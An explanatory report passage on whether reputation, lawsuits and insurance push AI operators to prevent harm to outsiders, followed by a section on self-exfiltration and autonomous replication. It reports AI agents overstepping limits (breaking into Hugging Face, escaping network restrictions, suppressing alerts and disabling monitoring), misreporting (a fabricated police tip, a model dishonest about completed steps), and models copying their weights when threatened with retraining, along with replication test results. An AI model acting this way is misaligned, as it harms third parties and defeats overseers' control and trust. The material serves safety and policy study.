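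*Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that one of the same agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. In both cases, the organisation that received the false information prevented most of the harm. The operator had apparently not stopped its agent from submitting real forms.

A restriction on hacking would not have stopped the tip, because the agent used the website as the public is meant to. Searching for hostile aims would not have helped either, since nothing suggests that the agent had anything against the police or the victim's family; it had to fill in a form and had no true information to enter.

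### Internal use and outside victims

These agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were all in training or testing when they caused the harm, and none was working for a customer. Some ran on models that their developers never intended to sell. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would therefore have taken effect too late to help Hugging Face, and would never have applied to the research model that led the attack.

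Internal use can be riskier for outsiders than release. Developers test models with fewer safeguards, partly for good reasons, and run many copies at once. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. But customers use models in far more places than developers test them, so a lower rate of harm per task doesn't necessarily mean less total harm.

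Outsiders are also poorly placed to protect themselves. A customer knows it is running an agent and can watch what the agent does, but a third party usually learns about the agent only after something has gone wrong, and may have to wait for the operator to explain.

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the operator told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
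| Australian Medicare statistics | June | August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and had begun replacing stolen credentials. The other two victims waited much longer. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in the Medicare case to checking the facts. OpenAI sent that notice to a public mailbox for security reports. Anthropic notified Philadelphia police 81 days after the tip, but only nine days after finding it.

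Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case therefore occurred before the incident was noticed, and a duty to report known incidents would not have shortened that period. The Medicare case also needed faster reporting, because others could have found and used the same weakness as the agent while OpenAI checked its facts.

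## Scandal, lawsuits and insurance: how harm to others comes back to the operator

The operator loses little from harm to a third party until somebody notices the harm and traces it to the operator's system. After that, the operator may lose customers, staff, investors and time, and may have to defend itself in court. A scandal is therefore usually a second loss, which the operator suffers after somebody else has been harmed. Scandals raise the operator's own loss (L_o), and lawsuits can raise the share of other people's losses that it pays (a), so both affect how carefully a selfish operator will treat third parties.

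### A loss that depends on disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered its systems, but the public didn't learn that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents until OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July. During those five days, the attack was already harming Hugging Face but had not harmed OpenAI's reputation.

Other incidents stay hidden for longer. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases by mid-November. AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

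Suppose a scandal would cost an operator $40 million, and there is a 5% chance that its agents do something scandalous this year. If every incident becomes public, the expected loss is $2 million. If only a third do, the expected loss falls to about $670,000, and a $1 million precaution that removes the risk no longer pays for itself. The operator can also reduce its expected loss by hiding incidents instead of preventing them.

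Openness can also create legal risk for the operator. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency. In October, it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then cited this report in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta had good reason to cite it, but other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems.

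When the harm is offensive output, the public often sees it immediately. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI ran on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content. But on 14 July, the US defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

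Grok's targets were harmed first, and xAI evidently didn't lose this customer over the scandal. The scandal may still have hurt xAI financially, because other customers may have quietly gone elsewhere and xAI may earn less than the contract's upper limit. The incident was only partly a case of misalignment, because xAI had instructed Grok not to worry about offending people.

### What OpenAI gave up after July

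OpenAI's losses after the Hugging Face attack were much larger, although the attack did not cause all of them.

OpenAI first lost the use of the research model that led the attack, which it had paid to train. It deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. Experts told *Fortune* that investigating the attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

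The delays probably cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $500 million of computing a year would add about $100 million to the bill.

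OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have critical cyber capabilities. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It has an interest in saying this, but the evidence about Astra did lead to extra monitoring of that model. OpenAI would probably have adopted some of these safeguards even if Hugging Face had never noticed the breach.

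In a separate incident in September, a model that was not supposed to have internet access exploited a flaw in network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. This led to another pause, in which OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) adds that it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had completed. These faults would mainly have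 harmed OpenAI's customers, so the cancelled launch is weak evidence that harm to outsiders makes a developer stop. But a company under investigation in several places may apply a stricter standard than it would have the year before.

Harm to others can also affect the operator through investors. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said that "given everything happening with safety" this was a bad time to take the company public. However, in June, the month before the attack, OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026), so the attack may have settled a decision that was already under discussion.

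The delay could still be very expensive. If OpenAI had planned to raise $50 billion by listing its shares and instead borrowed it for a year at 8%, it would pay $4 billion in interest. A 10% chance of a scandal delaying the listing for a year would therefore be an expected loss of $400 million.

There is less evidence that OpenAI lost customers. The company says the July events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, which would mean customers had no losses of their own. Florida has since alleged that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' images and posted them online (National Law Review, 2026). If that is true, users have a more personal reason to leave.

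OpenAI moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Business Today also reports that many safety researchers resigned after the break-ins. One researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so the anger extends beyond the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

An operator can therefore shift part of the harm from a scandal onto others too. Altman told TIME that "people are pretty negative on AI", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). If people blame AI in general for one company's break-in, its rivals lose business too, and the company has less to fear from its own carelessness.

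But rivals can gain as well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, which could have put it and OpenAI on different release schedules. Anthropic also continued with its plans for a stock listing. An operator that expects its rivals to get ahead during a pause will count that as a reason not to pause.

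### Three lawsuits without the main victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer access and unfair competition laws by disabling cyber guardrails and giving its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms" of its decisions an unfair business practice (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

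A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But it doesn't prove LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* that LASST isn't asking for damages and that Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and was defending it when National Law Review covered the case.

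Even if LASST wins everything it has asked for, Hugging Face will get nothing from the case. Hugging Face may have good reasons not to sue. OpenAI has given it access to a programme for cyber defenders, and Hugging Face's chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI for working with the company. Victims sometimes prefer a useful business relationship or a private settlement to years in court. When they do, the operator faces less legal pressure than the size of the harm would suggest.

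Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and any profits from the conduct. The original suit was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. It came after prosecutors had read the chatbot's conversations with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University.

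The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The people who decide whether to stop a system may otherwise lose only their jobs if the company fails. Personal liability makes them bear some of the loss themselves.

On 28 September, Florida asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, citing the Hugging Face attack among its reasons. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine, because it would remove the benefit of carrying on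 (B).

California's suit, filed on 16 November, was the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

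OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. No court had ruled on California's claims by 17 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

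In August, after the scandal, OpenAI said that staff who receive its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. California alleges that when the agent reached the outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. If this is true, two months of bad publicity and expensive new monitoring had made OpenAI quicker to notice a problem, but it still didn't stop the run promptly.

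California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, any profits from the misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It names two OpenAI organisations as defendants. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation:

| If the court counts each... | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
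|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Action that Hugging Face recovered from its records | 17,600 | $88 million |

Business Today calls OpenAI's possible stock offering "trillion-dollar". For a company worth $1 trillion, even $88 million is less than 0.01% of its value. The $400,000 penalty is a tenth of the lowest estimate of the cost of the computing that OpenAI used to investigate the attack.

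The penalty could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled. With two million misled customers, it would reach $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value. The order to change its practices could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

California also has a financial stake in OpenAI's success. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a government that depends on an operator's success may prefer a settlement that lets the operator keep growing.

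### When an operator cannot pay

Courts can order an operator to pay for all the harm it causes, but they can't collect more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell argued that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do will take too little care and have less reason to buy insurance.

If W is everything the operator owns, its expected loss is no longer p(L_o + a·L_t) but

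p × min(L_o + a·L_t, W).

Suppose a developer owns $10 billion and expects to earn $300 million from a new system. There is a 1% chance that the system causes a disaster costing other people $500 billion, and the law makes the developer pay for all of it. The expected harm to others is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. That is less than it expects to earn, so it runs the system. Self-interest alone would stop it only if it owned more than $30 billion.

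The limit also changes which precautions are worth buying. A shutdown system that reduced the cost of the disaster from $500 billion to $50 billion would save other people an expected $4.5 billion. It would be worth nothing to the developer, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Better testing that halved the chance of a disaster would be worth $50 million to the developer and $2.5 billion to everyone else. So a selfish developer has some reason to make disasters less likely, but none to make them smaller unless it can bring the cost below $10 billion.

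The problem is less serious for richer operators. If the developer in this example were worth $1 trillion, it would take the full $5 billion into account and stop. A start-up running the same model would be more dangerous because it has little to lose. But a rich company could recreate the problem by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

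However, victims may not be able to collect a company's full market value, because the disaster itself can reduce it. Suppose the trillion-dollar developer causes $500 billion of harm, and its value falls to $100 billion because customers and staff leave. The prospect of losing $900 billion should have given its owners plenty of reason to be careful, but the victims can collect at most $100 billion, which leaves $400 billion of their losses unpaid.

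### Insurance in late 2026

Insurance could reduce this problem if the law required operators to buy liability insurance for more than their assets are worth. Insurers would then charge careless operators more, or refuse to cover them. But nobody sells enough cover. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, which is 0.5% of a $10 billion loss.

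George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that the whole cyber insurance market was worth only about $15 billion in 2025.

Companies that merely use AI are also unsure whether they are covered. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither include nor exclude AI. This year Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, calls excluding AI a "backward step" and will advise its clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on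 it. Marsh negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, so it wants broad cover.

The victim of a break-in is usually in a better position than the operator, as the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, and it may pay for investigating the attack, restoring data and lost business. If the victim's insurer pays, it ends up bearing the loss unless it sues the operator to recover the money. Insurers often have the right to do this, and may be more willing to sue than a victim that wants to stay on good terms with the operator.

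The operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on outsiders. A policy for professional errors may cover them, but generally only if the operator is accused of a wrong of its own, such as failing to contain its agent. Many policies also exclude harm the insured company caused intentionally. Stewarts argues that an agent's "deliberate" attack should not count as intentional harm by its operator, but this is uncertain.

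An operator may therefore have cover for carelessness but not for an accident it couldn't have prevented or for harm it chose to risk. If an operator read a warning and carried on, its insurer could argue that it chose the harm. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use an internal safety report to deny cover to a company's directors. That might make directors act on such reports, but it might also make them prefer not to receive any.

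For insurance, the number of incidents can matter as much as their cause. Suppose agents break into 41 servers and do $500,000 of damage to each, and the victim's policy requires it to pay the first $1 million of each event. If all the break-ins count as one event, the victim pays $1 million and the insurer pays $19.5 million. If they count as 41 events, the insurer pays nothing. With much larger losses, the victim might prefer 41 events, because the policy's payout limit could apply to each one separately.

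Even a small policy can be useful, because insurers often test an AI system before agreeing to cover it. This gives the operator an outside opinion on p, which it may otherwise estimate badly. But an insurer with $50 million at stake has reason to investigate only the first $50 million of harm.

Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above a certain amount. This would help victims, but taxpayers would ultimately bear those losses, and operators would have even less to fear from the largest disasters. The government would need to charge for the cover, or set safety conditions, to avoid subsidising the most dangerous systems.

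### What California counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

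SB 53 excludes loss of equity value from property damage, so a $90 billion fall in a developer's market value after a scandal would not count as a catastrophe under the law. But $1.5 billion of damage to the developer's own data centres could, because the definition does not depend on who owns the property.

This seems sensible. A fall in share value often reflects the market's estimate of later lawsuits and lost customers, so adding it to the original harm could count some losses twice. Doing so would also let a developer describe protecting its share price as preventing a catastrophe, much as Anthropic once counted damage to itself towards the risk to everyone.

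The requirement for a single incident is more questionable. If agents broke into 100 companies in 100 separate incidents and did $50 million of damage each time, the total would be $5 billion, but no incident would reach the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 covers the kind of behaviour seen in the attack on Hugging Face, a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. The law also caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

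### Whether reputation and liability are enough

OpenAI stopped using a model, delayed training and rewrote its security rules before any court had ordered it to do anything. This is the best evidence that the consequences of harming others might be enough to make an operator more careful. An operator that wanted to avoid all this would have had good reason to watch its agents more closely in May.

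OpenAI may even have lost more from the attack than Hugging Face did. For a publicised break-in, then, the operator's total cost can be larger than the harm to outsiders. This is unlikely to be true of very small or very large harms. The following figures are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Harm | Loss to others | Cost to the operator | Operator's cost as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
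| Agents fill a volunteer's website with messages | $500 | Nothing | 0% |
| Agents break into a well-known company | $30 million | $100 million | 333% |
| Agents cause a disaster that bankrupts their operator | $500 billion | $10 billion | 2% |

The volunteer probably won't sue, whereas the well-known company has lawyers, customers and journalists asking questions. In the disaster, everyone knows who is responsible, but the operator has run out of money.

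Reputation and liability can also help prevent disasters that begin in the same way as smaller harms, because the same precautions often work against both. Monitoring that stops a $30 million break-in might also stop a $500 billion disaster, and the operator already has reason to pay for it. Reputation and liability help less with disasters that don't begin with a smaller scandal, and they give the operator less reason to pay for precautions that only matter in a disaster, such as the shutdown system in the earlier example.

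Operators also have to foresee harm to others if the threat of scandal or lawsuits is to deter them. OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face but treated them as a problem with its own servers. Its staff didn't realise that outsiders were at risk, so the possibility of a delayed listing or of lawsuits in two states could not influence them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. If fear of scandal and lawsuits were enough to make each company slow down, they would have less need of an industry-wide agreement. But an agreement might also suit companies that are already ahead, so their support for one doesn't prove that liability has failed. US legislators are considering requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, an approach that wouldn't depend on anyone paying after a disaster.

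Liability could deter operators more if courts also charged them for disasters they risked but didn't cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that an operator was risking a much larger one. If a break-in that caused $30 million in harm had a 0.1% chance of becoming a $500 billion disaster, the operator would owe an extra $500 million, which it could pay while it was still in business.

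But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation are likely to be constitutional, which would probably keep this award below $300 million. And courts generally award punitive damages only to a victim that proves its own loss, which Hugging Face is not trying to do in any of the three lawsuits.

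## Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication

An AI system that keeps itself running on computers nobody gave it may have no operator to sue, insure or bind by court order. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power and runs further copies of itself without human help.

A model can exfiltrate itself without replicating autonomously, or the reverse. A model that copies its weights to an online storage account with no processors has exfiltrated itself, but the files do nothing until someone runs them. An agent with a key to its developer's paid API can start a thousand more copies of itself without holding the weights, but the developer can stop them all by revoking the key.

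Only replication matters for open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, because anyone can already download their weights. Copying an agent's notes doesn't count as self-exfiltration either. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, a simulated Gemini agent copied its memory files to a public website before a shutdown, but those files couldn't run by themselves.

### What a copy needs to keep running

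A copy that survives without its developer needs four things, roughly in this order:

1. The weights, or access to a service that runs the model.
2. Computing power, which it can rent or steal.
3. Money, unless it steals everything it uses.
4. Persistence, meaning that it can move or restart when somebody shuts it down.

A model that is fairly good at each step could still usually fail to complete all four. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each one, it would complete them all only about 13% of the time.

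Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the third requirement as a break-even condition for agents that pay for their own operation. If R is the agent's revenue over some period, it can keep going when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, making payments, and repeating failed work.

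Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent of a single A100, a processor that can run a capable small model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover an A100 at the lower price and leave about $32 for other expenses. A larger model that needs two H100 processors would cost $840 to $1,344 a week, far more than the blog earned.

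### Who bears the loss

When a model exfiltrates itself, the developer is harmed first, because its model weights are no longer secret, even though it still has them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the copy is also entirely outside the developer's control. Whoever obtains the copy can train away its safety measures and use it for their own AI research or for large-scale misuse.

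The developer also loses the ability to switch the system off, and this loss matters more to other people than to the developer. Suppose an agent does $100,000 of damage a day to outsiders. If the developer notices and stops it after ten days, the damage is $1 million, but if the agent has escaped and runs for a year, the damage is $36.5 million. The developer has to stop the agent before it escapes, when there may be no visible damage.

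After that, the losses fall on anyone the copies attack or whose resources they use. A thousand copies that each need an A100 at $2 an hour use about $17.5 million of computing power a year. Third parties bear this cost even if the copies do nothing else. It falls on the owners of the computing power if the copies steal it, or on fraud victims if the copies rent it with money from fraud.

When an agent replicates through a paid service with somebody else's access key, the key's owner is harmed first because they get the bill. The developer may even earn money from it. When an open-weight model replicates, the developer loses no secret, so the first loss falls on the owner of the first computer the model takes over.

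Developers with secret weights have a strong selfish reason to prevent escape, because a rival with a stolen copy could undercut them. But that reason applies only to the theft, not to the damage escaped copies could do to others.

### When there is nobody to sue

Suppose an escaped copy of a model empties a small company's bank account. The company could sue the developer, which was the last organisation able to stop the copy. But the company would have to show which model took the money, which may be hard if the copy has changed its tools and instructions several times, and suing the developer wouldn't stop the copy.

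Agents that somebody launches on purpose raise a similar problem. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release self-funding agents to make money or as an experiment, and they warn that an agent told to earn revenue may discover that crime pays better. If the person who launched it wanted only honest work, the crime would be misalignment. By then that person may be anonymous, dead or no longer in control.

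How the agent handles its money affects whether anybody remains responsible. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies share a cryptocurrency wallet with the person who launched them, that person can cut off their funds and is an obvious person to sue. If each copy has its own wallet but pays its creator a share of the surplus, investigators may be able to trace the payments, but the creator can't cut off the copies' funds. If each copy keeps everything it earns, no person profits from the copies or controls them. Qu and colleagues think the arrangements that pay the creator are likely to come first, which would be better for victims.

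Qu and colleagues also consider letting victims sue the agent itself, much as people sue companies. A court could then seize its funds or require it to carry insurance. They worry that its creator could use it to avoid liability, so they would keep people liable if they help deploy the agent or benefit from it. Another weakness is that a copy that earns just enough to pay its rent has almost nothing to seize, so it would be judgment-proof like a bankrupt developer, but permanently. Qu and colleagues also note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, so a court order would work only when the money passed through a business that complied.

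ITWeb, a South African technology publication, argued in 2026 that no regulation in force addresses an agent that funds itself and replicates, because existing law always depends on identifying whoever deployed the system. This is fair for the period after an escape, but some rules apply earlier. Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires signatories to protect against self-exfiltration by their models. Such rules matter more here than in other threat models because there may be nobody to penalize after an escape.

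### Tests of the separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results from RepliBench, the institute's own set of tests. The tests break replication into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

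The models were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The tasks are also simpler than what a model would have to do outside the tests.

In an earlier round of RepliBench, AISI reported that the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would reach 50%. This scoring is a reasonable way to measure danger if a model can keep trying unnoticed, but not if the first failure raises an alarm.

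### Completed copies in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself in full. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models from eight families. Each model used software that let it plan, type commands and see the results. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, but point out that it already had access to the computer it copied itself to.

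Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed that advantage in more than 1,000 runs published in May 2026. The model had to break into a second computer, copy a full set of weights and supporting software to it, and get the copy to answer questions. The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen's instead.

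The table shows results for six models. The last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Refused | Copied the weights | Got a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 13% | 13% |
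| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4.5's results show why copying the weights and running them need separate treatment. It moved the weights to the target in 32 of 37 runs but got a working copy in only 6. All three Claude models were already good at breaking in, so most of the improvement over nine months came from the later steps, which AISI had found weakest in 2025. OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs.

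Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same until one was running on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers ended the experiment there.

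In separate tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain of copies in 1,000 would get through all three targets. But a copy that could make 20 independent attempts at 6% each would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, so low success rates are reassuring only if someone notices the failed attempts.

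These experiments were easier than real replication in several ways. The models received instructions to break into a named target. Each target had one simple weakness, no defensive layers, login details that a real application would rarely store there, and processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such a computer, which they did not test. The experiments also did not test whether a Claude or GPT model could get its own weights past its developer's security.

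Anthropic has since tested self-replication on much cheaper targets, poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. It announced the experiments on 12 October 2026, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Models with under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

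Anthropic projected that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. This order suggests that the earliest replicators would spread their software while relying on a model running elsewhere. They would be easier to stop because whoever ran that model could cut them off.

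### Whether models try to escape

These experiments show that models can copy themselves when asked, but the evidence that they try to escape unprompted is much weaker. Air and colleagues summarise three earlier studies in which models made such attempts under particular conditions. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In the third, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that another model would replace them.

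The gap between 0.5% and 35% suggests that a specific threat to the model's aims matters far more than the opportunity to leave. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's conclusion that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. AISI reached that conclusion before the incidents of 2026, but those mostly involved agents trying to finish a task.

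None of AISI, Air and colleagues, or Anthropic describes a case outside a test in which a model took its own secret weights from its developer and kept itself running.

### Anthropic's assessment

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems to leak its own weights unnoticed. The model would probably have to reason about the plan in text that monitors could read, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. If it did escape, it might soon shut down because it ran out of money or made technical errors.

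By April, Anthropic had downgraded monitoring from a moderate to a weak protection against self-exfiltration for Claude Mythos Preview. It still thought running a hidden operation would be near or beyond the model's limits, but it no longer listed the model's weakness at funding itself as a separate protection. Its argument therefore relied more on the model having no goal of escaping and on the claim that an escape would do limited harm.

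Anthropic thinks an escape attempt would most likely be an extreme workaround during a long, difficult task for which outside computers would be useful. This is plausible because other agents have taken tokens and broken into servers to finish their work. A search for hostile aims could therefore miss the most likely cause, as it could with the break-ins. But an agent that moves its weights to a faster computer to meet a deadline has less reason to hide the move than one that wants freedom, and Anthropic expects it wouldn't try to.

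Anthropic also argues that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it, because the failed attempt would warn the developer that its model was dangerous. Suppose Anthropic would catch 80% of attempts, and a successful escape would do $10 billion of damage. The argument then holds if each warning is worth more than $2.5 billion. If Anthropic would catch only 50%, each warning must be worth more than $10 billion. A warning could be worth that much if the company acted on it and avoided building something worse. But OpenAI's response to its agents' messages in the weeks before July shows that a company may not act on a warning.

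Developers' formal rules have moved in the same direction as Anthropic's view of the stakes. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't require them, and the 2026 version removed it from that list of triggers. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Both companies made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising quickly. Loosening the rules as the ability rises is consistent if replication by itself does little harm, but the policies then depend heavily on that judgement.

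### Self-sovereign agents and the July attack

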